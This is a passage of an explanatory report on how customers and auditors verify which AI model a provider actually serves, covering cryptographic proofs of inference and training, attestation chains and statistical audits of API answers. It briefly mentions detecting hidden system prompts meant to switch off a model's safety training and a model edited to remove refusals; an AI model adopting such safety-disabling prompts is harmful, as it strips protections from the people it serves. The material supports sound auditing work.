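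Providers can reduce the number of tokens needed by sending compressed activations, the intermediate values inside the model, along with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues' version of this method detected 4-bit weights from only 2 tokens. However, matching activations show only that the provider ran the right model over the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer and then run the right model over it. This could still save money, since Karvonen and colleagues estimate that processing a finished text is several times cheaper than generating it, though they argue that the provider would still have to do the computation it wanted to avoid.

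Recomputation suits open models best. Anyone can send an open model's provider a request at temperature 0, where there is no random draw, and recompute the answer. For a closed model, the verifier would need the weights, the hidden prompts and the seed, and Song points out that a customer never has these. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes combining recomputation with protected hardware. The provider records the activations between blocks of layers, along with their hashes. The client later picks a block and recomputes it inside a TEE, so the TEE has to hold only that block.

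### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A customer can use a cryptographic proof to check that an answer came from particular weights, without having the weights or trusting a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to specific weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's prompt. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

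Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how a prover can convince a verifier that a calculation was done correctly. The prover first rewrites the calculation as equations over a finite field, such as whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The *sumcheck* protocol checks a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. Each time, the prover supplies a small polynomial, and the verifier responds with a randomly chosen number that determines what the next polynomial must add up to. A prover who started with a false total will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer at some point. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed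 beforehand.

Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but generating one is slow. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while the field elements used in proofs have between 31 and about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, and these values can take up far more memory than the model.

The computing resources needed to prove inference fell sharply in 2026. In November, Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, a research prototype that they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights and can then use that commitment for roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB,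 and a customer can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives figures for two other systems, VerInf and Attestable, which the table compares with FlashProve and the older zkLLM.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2.6 (2,048 tokens in 803 seconds) | Xia and colleagues |
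| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 (1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours) | Infobae |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 to 77 | Infobae |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 | Help Net Security |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so the table shows orders of magnitude rather than a ranking. Attestable reported its own figures and has not published its code. *Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token, but part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable does not yet hide the weights.

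FlashProve still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, so proving every answer is impractical, but proving a sample is feasible. If a provider had to prove one request in 1,000, chosen at random after it had answered, proving would add roughly 7 to 9% to its GPU time.

For now, FlashProve's greater limitation is that it proves a different calculation from the one providers normally run. Equations over a finite field need exact whole numbers, so the proof covers an integer version of the model, while ordinary services use floating-point numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated by the ordinary floating-point model matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest provider would have to serve the integer version or agree on a looser rule, which brings back the problem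 of deciding how much deviation to tolerate. According to Infobae, the prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and does not support random sampling. Its developers formally checked the protocol's security but do not guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the fast software agree in every detail.

Song, an independent researcher, proposes to prove the floating-point calculation itself. In FlashProve-Next, the provider commits to a record of the real run, and the proof covers randomly chosen pieces of it, each within a small allowance for rounding. Because the proof covers only a sample, a provider could skip just under half of the computation behind every answer and still pass at the default settings. Lowering that limit to a tenth multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Song defends the default by arguing that common ways of cheating, such as sending the request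 to a smaller model, introduce errors into nearly every piece. This is plausible when the whole model is substituted, but the system is far from practical use. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds of GPU time.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that is faster than a full zkLLM proof but provides less certainty. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and later reveals a few of them, with the weights that connect them. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for the zkLLM proof. However, the new proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB, and every check discloses a few of the weights.

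Each of these proofs identifies the model only by its commitment. A buyer who wants the model an auditor examined must know that the auditor's results refer to the same commitment, just as a user of a signed file must know which signer to expect.

### Records of a training run

Evidence about training can link a finished model to the weights it started from. In the simplest scheme, the developer saves checkpoints and logs the data, settings and random seeds used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the logged steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Xia and colleagues group this kind of replay with methods that have low overhead but give only statistical guarantees.

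Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published a more ambitious design in June 2026. Before training, the developer publishes

h = H(H(architecture) ‖ root(data) ‖ root(w₀)),

where H is a hash function, w₀ the initial weights and ‖ means that the values are joined end to end. Each root is the top of a Merkle tree, a tree of digests that fixes a whole collection and lets the developer show later that one item belongs to it without revealing the others. During training, the GPUs compute further roots from the intermediate values of each step and add them to a public chain. An auditor can then pick a step. The developer reruns it and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights, data and architecture give the recorded values.

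A developer could in principle invent a consistent log of a run that never took place. The design therefore adds devices, preferably owned by the auditor, that record digests of the traffic between machines in the data centre.

Replay requires every step to give bit-identical results. Enforcing this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on eight GPUs. Larger runs often split single layers across GPUs, and there the settings that guarantee identical results cut communication bandwidth by 64 to 89%, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing new software for this case. One checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 GB, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 TB. They estimate a total overhead of roughly 2 to 10% of training cost and about 36 months of work to reach a deployable proof of concept. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts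 models or reinforcement learning, which they call increasingly important at the frontier.

Proofs of fine-tuning are closer to practical use. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA proves one training step of an adapter in 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself takes. Protected hardware adds less overhead. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), ordinary GPUs do the heavy arithmetic, while a protected processor holds the model's state, repeats a random part of the work and stores the evidence.

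If every training step passes verification, the final weights descend from the initial ones. If the initial weights came from a public random seed, a verifier can regenerate them and confirm that the developer did not start from someone else's model. Spot checks give much weaker evidence of lineage than of general honesty. A developer who falsifies 1% of 100,000 steps will almost certainly fail a random check of 1,000. But replacing the model with a stolen one takes only a single false step, which the same check has a 1% chance of finding. An auditor concerned about lineage should therefore check the steps where the weights changed most first.

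Even a perfect record of a training run doesn't show where the training data came from. The commitment to the data fixes which files the developer used, but those files could contain another model's answers, so a developer could distill that model and still have a perfect record. The record also doesn't show that the provider now serves the final checkpoint. Checking that requires one of the methods for running services. Finally, the record has to start before training does, so it can't settle disputes about models trained without one.

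The term "proof of training" can also refer to a proof that has no bearing on lineage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed value of the training objective on inputs that an auditor picks. The proof took 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. It doesn't examine the training steps, so the time it takes doesn't depend on how long training lasted, and a stolen copy would pass as easily as the original.

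### The IETF draft on lifecycle attestation

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, tries to join records of training, files and answers into one chain. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI is the sole author. The file name begins with "draft-sharif" rather than "draft-ietf", the form used for drafts that an IETF working group has adopted. The header lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, but this is Sharif's aim, not an IETF decision. Version 00, dated 31 March 2026, expired on 2 October 2026. The draft is not a standard, and the IETF says such drafts should be cited only as work in progress.

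The chain consists of five signed records, each containing a digest of the one before:

- The training data record holds a Merkle root of the documents.
- The weight record holds a digest of the weights.
- The quantisation record, needed only for quantised models, holds the digests of both versions and the rounding error in each layer.
- The deployment record ties the digest of the deployed weights to a key for signing answers.
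- The answer record holds digests of the prompt and the output, with the time and a number used only once.

A consumer can follow the references from an answer back to the data. The rounding errors usefully supplement an ordinary signature, because an unusually large error in one layer may reveal that someone altered the weights during quantisation. The draft does not cover watermarks, fingerprints or tests of behaviour.

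The links may be false, as in any signed provenance record. The weight record does not show that training on the listed data produced those weights, as replaying a training step would. The deployment record does have a field for a report from attested hardware, which could show that the machine loaded the weights with that digest. But Sharif's nine steps for checking the full chain do not include verifying this report, so a consumer who followed them exactly would accept the chain even if the provider had put a worthless value in the field.

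## Statistical tests of the model behind an interface

A customer whose provider supplies no attestation, seed or proof can still test the service's answers against a reference. One such audit costs between a fraction of a cent and about a dollar, but if the answers fail the test, it can't identify which weights produced them.

### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gave the problem its current form. Before then, outside auditors mostly compared services by their scores on benchmarks of short questions, usually with the model choosing its most probable token at each step, which leaves the rest of the distribution unchecked.

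In a two-sample test, the auditor chooses some prompts, collects an equal number of answers from a service and from a reference with the same sampling settings, and tests whether one distribution could have produced both samples. The reference is usually a local copy of published weights. It can also be the same service at an earlier date, which lets the auditor check for undisclosed changes.

The main difficulty is the number of possible answers. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens to choose from at every position, so two samples of a few hundred answers may not have a single complete answer in common. Gao and colleagues therefore count partial agreement. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, k(y, y′) is the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic estimates a distance between distributions called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

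MMD = (mean k within the reference sample) + (mean k within the service's sample) − 2 × (mean k between the two samples).

If the service runs the claimed model, its answers match the reference's answers about as often as they match each other, and the statistic is close to zero.

Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the red fox" and "the red dog", and the service answers "a red fox" and "a red cat". The two reference answers agree at two positions, and so do the service's two answers. The four pairs with one answer from each source agree at 2, 1, 1 and 1 positions, which is 1.25 on average. The statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

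To judge whether 1.5 is large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the samples and compute the statistic again. The four answers can be divided into two pairs in three ways, which give 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The real division gives the largest value, but this would happen by chance one time in three, so the p-value is one third. Hundreds of answers can be divided in many more ways, so the p-value can be very small. An auditor who can sample the reference freely may instead draw both samples from it many times and see how large the statistic gets by chance.

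In simulations, Gao and colleagues had five models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, with an average of ten continuations per snippet, each up to 50 tokens long. At a significance level of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of the models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, which matters little because most people would accept either. It also detected a fine-tuned Llama 3 more than half the time after one pass through the fine-tuning data, even when that data was computer code and the test prompts were not.

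The 77.4% applies when the auditor can compare tokens, but services often return only text. Comparing characters instead lowers the power against quantisation and watermarks. The character-based test still detected every swap between 13 models except for pairs within the Llama family, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which it distinguished in 75% of trials. This weakness matters because running the 8B model under the 70B name is one of the most obvious ways for a provider to save money.

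In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies, where an endpoint is one model as one company serves it. The companies said that each endpoint served one of four Llama models. The team compared each endpoint's answers with those from the 32-bit and 16-bit weights that Meta had released, and counted a rejection only if the answers differed from both at the 1% level. They repeated the test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least five of the ten tests led to a rejection.

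Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, including Perplexity's for all four models. The endpoints of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI, as he discloses in the paper.) The failures are very unlikely to be due to chance, since an endpoint serving the unaltered model would fail one such test at most 1% of the time and would almost never fail five out of ten. The passes are less informative. Together's endpoints passed even though it was one of only two providers that disclosed an optimisation likely to change the answers, in its case quantisation. Either the quantisation had little effect on these models or the test missed it.

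### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, wanted a test that sends each prompt only once and uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. An auditor who asks the same odd question ten times is easy to notice. Their test moves the repetition to the auditor's own computer:

1. The auditor sends the service 100 prompts, once each. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
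2. A local copy of the claimed model answers each prompt 100 times.
3. The auditor runs every answer through the local copy and ranks the possible tokens at each position, starting with 1 for the most probable. The answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of its tokens, so a first-ranked token contributes 0 and a tenth-ranked one about 2.3.
4. For each prompt, the auditor computes the share of the 100 local answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
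5. The auditor tests whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the claimed model, its answer is one more draw from the distribution that produced the local answers, so it is equally likely to land anywhere among them. A substitute that often picks tokens to which the claimed model gives a low probability will produce too many shares close to 1. To measure the unevenness, the auditor sorts the n shares from r₁ to rₙ and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

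ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

With four prompts, shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 would give a value of about 0.02, while shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 would give about 0.61. The auditor rejects the claim if an honest service would produce a value at least as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute from none to all and averaged the power over that range, so their figures are lower than the power against complete substitution. Against 4-bit copies of three small models, their test's average power was between 0.39 and 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for model equality testing with the same number of requests. Hidden system prompts meant to switch off a model's safety training were easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

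The test failed on 8-bit copies of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Its average power was 0.049 on both, no better than flagging 5% of services at random. Model equality testing was also weak, at 0.04 and 0.09. An auditor therefore needs many more requests to catch 8-bit quantisation, or a different kind of evidence, such as the recomputation with shared seeds that Karvonen and colleagues propose.

The false accusation rate was also slightly above its target. When the "service" was the same model on another type of GPU, the test rejected it in 6 to 9% of trials instead of 5%, and model equality testing rejected it in 8 to 14%. Ordinary rounding differences between GPUs may explain some of this.

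The test's greatest limitation is that it needs a local copy of the model, so it works only on open models. It also requires 10,000 local answers for every 100 requests, which takes little compute for a 9-billion-parameter model but a lot for one with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Single-token answers

When asked to choose at random, language models favour certain answers, and these differ between models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. These preferences form a fingerprint that can be measured without access to weights or token probabilities, and each request uses about one output token.

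The full set of questions has ten tasks, including numbers, letters, colours, cities and coin flips, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. This gives 40 combinations of task and language. For each one, Bruckner compares two sets of answers by their Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where the sums run over the possible answers. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If the reference always says 42 and the service says 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is about 0.31. The auditor averages the divergences and accepts the claim if the result is below a threshold.

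Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for $34.44 through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers. He split each model's answers into two halves, then compared halves from the same model to simulate an honest service and halves from different models to simulate a substitution. He reports the *equal error rate*, a measure from biometrics that gives the error rate at the threshold where the test wrongly rejects honest services as often as it wrongly accepts substitutes. The rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations, which means a false accusation rate of 7.3% and a power of 92.7%. It was 9.5% with 16 combinations (240 requests) and 10.6% with eight (about 120 requests).

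An auditor should expect more errors than this in practice. Bruckner's honest comparisons used two halves of the same collection, served by the same mix of providers. When the reference came from a different provider than the answers under test, the AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The simulated substitutes were other models from the census, many unrelated to the claimed one. Bruckner argues that quantisation should shift the preferences too, but the equal error rate doesn't measure how often the test would catch a 4-bit copy.

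The method also excludes models that always reason before they answer, because the final word then depends on a hidden chain of text instead of a single draw. Some services turned out to use such models without disclosing it. They charged for 40 to 60 tokens per one-word answer but showed no reasoning.

### The relay audit of 2026

Miao and colleagues also use models' uneven choices among options, but turn them into a test with a p-value. Their audit has five multiple-choice questions, two in Chinese and three in English, each with a fixed list of options. The auditor first collects 1,000 answers to each question from a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own. The auditor can store these 5,000 reference answers and reuse them for every relay said to serve the same model. Each audit then takes 50 answers per question, or 250 requests.

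For each question, the auditor runs a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with the counts expected if both sources gave each answer at the same rate. Suppose the reference answered "7" 500 times in 1,000 and the relay answered "7" 10 times in 50. The combined rate is 510 in 1,050, or 48.6%, so the expected count for the relay is about 24. The observed count of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.00003.

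The auditor then has to combine five p-values, some of which may be uninformative because both models happen to favour the same answers. Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test:

T = mean of tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], and p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

The tangent is close to zero for p-values near one half and very large for very small ones. If one question gives 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 637 and the combined p-value is 0.0005. A simple average of the five p-values would be 0.4, which would hide the evidence from the first question. The approximation tolerates dependence between the questions, so the auditor doesn't have to treat each one as a separate experiment.

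The benchmark has 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, from ten families. Pairing each claimed model with each of the other 15 as its substitute gives 240 pairs, and Miao and colleagues ran 1,000 audits of each pair. The mean p-value was between 0.0001 and 0.001 for most pairs, compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 for services that ran the model they claimed to.

The hardest pair to distinguish was GLM-5.3 as the claimed model and Tencent's hy3 as the substitute, with a mean p-value of 0.0048. Because p-values can't be negative, a mean this low implies that at most about one audit in ten had a p-value above 0.05. The test's power at the 5% level was therefore at least 90% even for this pair.

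The false accusation rate is harder to infer from the headline results. For four claimed models, the audit reached the right decision in more than 99.5% of cases, averaged over the 16 models that might be answering. Only one of those 16 is the claimed model, so a test that caught every substitute could falsely accuse 8% of honest services and still score 99.5%.

For the four models with cost estimates, the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and it cost between $0.06 and $0.96 to build a reference. With fewer requests, accuracy depends more on the model. At ten answers per question, 97.8% of decisions were correct for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3.

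Miao and colleagues also tested how often their method identifies the substitute model after a rejection. It picked the right one of 15 candidates 63% of the time with one answer per question and 98% of the time with five. These tests were simulations that drew answers from the stored references, so they did not include the drift or differences in settings that separate a real relay from the developer's service.

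All 240 substitutions used separately released models, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well five simple questions would detect a 4-bit copy or a light fine-tune of the claimed model. Either variant may still give the same numbers and colours most often.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests to the service | Reported errors | Weakest reported case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Full answers; local weights or another trusted source | About 250 | 5% false accusations by design; median power 77% with access to tokens | 16-bit weights served as 32-bit |
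| Rank-based uniformity test (Zhu and colleagues) | Full answers; local weights | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | 6 to 9% false accusations across GPU types; average power 39 to 64% against 4-bit copies | 8-bit copies, no better than chance |
| Single-token answers (Bruckner) | One-word answers; a trusted endpoint | 240 | 9.5% for both kinds of error | Reference from another provider |
| Relay audit (Miao and colleagues) | One-word answers; 5,000 stored reference answers | 250 | 5% false accusations by design; power of at least 90% in all 240 pairs | hy3 served as GLM-5.3 |

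The rows can't be used to rank the tests, because each team chose its own substitutes. Telling GPT-6 Sol from Claude Sonnet 5.5 is much easier than telling a model from its own 8-bit copy. The error rates also apply only if an honest service uses much the same settings as the reference. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated the first two tests to accept a range of honest configurations, and neither could then detect a service that sent a tenth of its requests to another model. A provider that recognises an audit query may also treat it differently from ordinary traffic.

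### What audits of commercial services found

Customers who can't buy from the developer may be the most exposed to substitution. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 in countries the developer doesn't serve. The seller uses, or claims to use, its own account with the developer, and doesn't document where the answers come from.

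Zhang and colleagues started with the published code of papers at two large 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called language models through an interface, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team traced the addresses of these services to other code and found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the services. Four had shut down by the time the team wrote its paper.

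The team then audited 24 endpoints at three of the services. Eleven (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test, and three more gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own interface but only about 37% through each of the three services, so a study that used one of them would have understated the model's accuracy.

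The 46% figure covers only the three services that Zhang and colleagues chose for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They decline to extend it to the other 14. They use the term "deceptive model claim" only where the fingerprint matched a specific other model, and they add that even a match doesn't prove which model was running or what the operator intended.

Deviations also occur at ordinary hosting companies. Zhu and colleagues tested a few live services in 2025, and their test rejected Llama 3.2 3B as a match for the reference in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. Gemma 2 9B at Nebius looked closer to the reference, with rejections in 31% of trials.

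In data from July 2026, Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that served the same model, open or closed. Ten pairs (29%) exceeded his limit, which is the 5th percentile of the distances between different models. Exceeding it only means being further apart than the closest 5% of different models, so he overstates the finding when he describes these pairs as further apart than two distinct models typically are. The typical distance between different models was 0.463. Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail were 0.716 apart, clearly more than that, but GPT-4 at Azure and at OpenAI were only 0.392 apart.

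Conversely, Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Two halves of a single model's answers are typically 0.140 apart. This is good reason to examine Palmyra's origins more closely, but it isn't proof, because the census contains more than 13,000 pairs of models and some unrelated pairs will look alike by chance in a search that large.

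The shares in these audits are all between 29% and 46%, but they cannot be combined into a general rate of cheating because none of the audits counted substitutions. Gao and colleagues counted differences from published weights. Bruckner counted differences between providers, either of which could be the one that deviated. Zhang and colleagues examined a market that exists to get around the developers' restrictions.

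### What a deviation does not reveal

Even consistent rejection can have a trivial cause rather than a substituted model. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's inference service, model equality testing rejected the service in 100% of trials because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position in the comparison. After the team restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test, which doesn't compare strings by position, had rejected the service in only 19% of trials even with the space missing.

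The size of a deviation doesn't identify its cause. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which could mean that Perplexity was running another model. Its answers were also less varied than the reference's. In one example, it completed the description of a book with the same publisher and year in all three samples, while the reference gave different ones. Sampling the genuine weights at a lower temperature than requested would produce the same pattern, and the outputs alone don't show which explanation is right.

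Quantisation is just as hard to distinguish from other changes, because it may shift the answers about as much as a light fine-tune or a wrongly implemented sampling setting. Bruckner lists updated weights, developer-approved quantisation and caching among the innocent explanations for his anomalies. He also found plain faults, such as one model's only provider returning an error for every question about numbers while answering all the others normally.

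A deviation doesn't necessarily mean that the customer is getting worse answers. Gao and colleagues compared the statistical distance between versions of a model with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy. Some of the largest distances were between versions that both failed almost every problem, but in different ways.

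An auditor can narrow down the cause by collecting reference answers for the likely explanations as well as for the claimed model. If the interface's answers fit only a 4-bit copy, quantisation becomes the best explanation. If they fit the claimed model at a lower temperature, the provider probably has a configuration problem. However, an auditor would not have prepared a reference for an unexpected fault such as a missing space.

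### How many accusations are correct

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 services, of which 3% substitute another model and the rest match the reference perfectly. The test has a false accusation rate of 5% and a power of 90%, which is comparable to the better results above.

| | Test rejects | Test accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes another model | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Serves the claimed model | 48.5 | 921.5 | 970 |
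| Total | 75.5 | 924.5 | 1,000 |

Only 27 of about 76 accusations are correct, or 36%. In general, if a share s of services substitute, the share of correct accusations is

(s × power) / (s × power + (1 − s) × false accusation rate).

Lowering the false accusation rate to 1%, with the same power, raises the share of accusations that are correct to 74%. Testing only services that already look suspicious helps more. If 30% of those services substitute a different model, 89% of accusations are correct at the original error rates. The same test result therefore justifies more suspicion of an anonymous reseller with an implausibly low price than of a large cloud company.

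Repeating the test on the rejected services clears most honest services that failed by chance, but one that drops a space or adds a system prompt will fail again for the same reason. If the two results were independent, which requires that all the honest services failed by chance, about 24 of the 27 substitutes and only 2 or 3 of the honest services would fail again, and 91% of the remaining accusations would be correct. If half of the falsely accused services had a lasting cause of failure, only 49% of the accusations would be correct after the second test.

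The auditor can do better by choosing a second test with different weaknesses. For example, the rank-based test would usually have cleared the Mistral service with the missing space.

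## Permitted changes in how a model is served

A test that compares a service with one reference will keep rejecting an honest provider that serves the claimed model in a legitimate way that differs from the reference. For example, the provider may have added a system prompt, changed the temperature or switched off the model's reasoning.

### Simple and composite null hypotheses

Let P_S be the distribution of the service's answers, and P(M, g) the distribution of the claimed model M's answers in deployment g. The *simple null hypothesis* names one deployment, g₀:

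H₀: P_S = P(M, g₀).

The *composite null hypothesis* allows every deployment on a list G:

H₀: P_S = P(M, g) for some g in G.

Suppose a model answers "7" 50% of the time with reasoning off and 90% of the time with reasoning on, and the auditor collected the reference with reasoning off. If a service answers "7" 88 times in 100, the result clearly contradicts the simple null, but it fits the composite null well if the list of permitted deployments includes both modes. To reject the composite null, the auditor needs evidence against every deployment on the list.

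### Nine honest deployments of one model

In November 2026, Lu and colleagues examined what happens to existing tests when an honest provider changes its settings. They studied coding agents, where the provider controls the reasoning mode and often adds instructions of its own. They served Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that they considered legitimate:

- the default;
- the developer's recommended settings for reasoning;
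- two sets of settings with reasoning off;
- a generic system prompt, and one that gives the model a role;
- added notes about the user's project;
- the developer's 8-bit checkpoint, and 8-bit rounding by the serving software.

They then audited these services with six published methods, and each method rejected honest services in at least one configuration. With reasoning off, three methods rejected every audit: model equality testing, the rank-based uniformity test and IRIS, the method from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*. Over all nine configurations, model equality testing and IRIS each rejected 22.2% of audits of honest services. That is two ninths, so the two configurations without reasoning probably account for all of these rejections. The rank-based test rejected 70.4%.

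Some methods rely on evidence that serving settings should not affect. *AgentProv* (2026) offers a model several equivalent tools and records which one it picks, on the theory that a system prompt changes the wording of an answer more than the choice of tool. In its developers' trials, IRIS flagged a small change of temperature 8% of the time, compared with 78% for a different model. But these methods seem robust only to the changes their developers anticipated. IRIS failed when reasoning was off, and Lu and colleagues' version of AgentProv rejected 50.9% of the honest audits.

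The false accusations came mainly from using too few reference configurations, not from the choice of evidence. When Lu and colleagues compared their own evidence with the default configuration alone, they falsely accused 68.6% of honest audits of Qwen3.5-27B. When they compared the same evidence with all nine configurations, the rate was 1.4%.

Across six combinations of open model and agent software, the single-reference test's average false accusation rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% when the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four. The average rate stayed at or below 3.9% when the test used the full list. An honest service in another configuration does differ from the reference, so with enough requests, a sensitive test that uses only that reference will reject the service almost every time.

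### Would a wider tolerance be enough?

An auditor could instead keep the single reference and allow a larger difference from it. Nobody has to negotiate a list of permitted settings, and the tolerance also covers settings that nobody thought of. Verifiers who recompute a provider's answers already handle rounding differences this way. The approach works if every permitted change alters the answers less than any substitution does.

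Lu and colleagues' coding agents don't meet this condition. Relative to ordinary variation between audits, the median distance from the default was 4.6 to 13.5 for three of the permitted configurations, but only 1.7 to 3.1 for three derivatives: the official 4-bit release, a version edited to remove refusals, and an edit that preserves the model's behaviour. Lu and colleagues then set the tolerance as favourably as they could, using the honest audits themselves to find the smallest value that let every honest configuration pass. At that tolerance, the test caught none of the three derivatives and only 26.3% of the audits of all substitutes.

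A list of permitted deployments can work better than a tolerance, as the example with the number 7 shows. A tolerance around 50 sevens in 100 that is wide enough to accept 90 must also accept 70. An auditor who compares the service with 50 and with 90 separately can reject 70, because neither deployment would plausibly produce it.

However, the coding tasks alone couldn't reliably separate the three derivatives from the claimed model, even using the nearest permitted configuration for comparison, because their behavior was too similar. Lu and colleagues also recalibrated the existing tests over the whole list of permitted configurations. This removed most of the false accusations, but every test missed at least one substitute. Model equality testing perfectly separated all the substitutes for five closed models, yet ranked the refusal-free version of Qwen3.5-27B worse than chance. An auditor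 doesn't know beforehand which test will work for a given model, so Lu and colleagues combine several.

### Writing the permitted deployments into the claim

In CertClaim, their method, a claim consists of a model and a list of permitted deployments. Each entry fixes the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, the provider's system prompt and added context, and the number format. An honest provider uses one entry throughout an audit but doesn't have to say which. The audit then has four steps:

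1. The auditor runs the claimed model on coding tasks in every permitted deployment, usually in 4 to 16 batches for each.
2. The auditor gives the service new tasks of the same kind. A batch has three tasks, each in two versions that differ in one respect, such as whether the prompt asks the agent to check its work. The auditor records how the agent proceeds, how many calls it makes and how much it writes. Separate questions, called probes, provide further evidence. For open models, one probe is a rank-based test that uses the weights.
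3. For each deployment g, the auditor shuffles the service's results with the claimed model's and computes p-values for the difference.
4. The auditor combines all the evidence about each deployment:

   p_g = min{1, (1 + E) × min(p_tasks, p₁, …, p_E)},

   where p_tasks summarises the coding tasks and p₁ to p_E come from the E probes. The factor 1 + E corrects for the extra chances of a small p-value. The auditor rejects the claim only if the largest p_g on the list is at most 5%.

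This rule controls false accusations because an honest provider's actual deployment is on the list. The auditor can reject the claim only by rejecting that deployment too, which happens at most 5% of the time. This limit holds for any list length or audit size, as long as the claimed model behaves the same way during calibration and the audit.

Combining the evidence within each deployment also prevents a substitute from passing by resembling one deployment in its coding and another in its answers to probes. Suppose the corrected p-values are as follows:

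| Deployment | Coding tasks | Probes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Reasoning off | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

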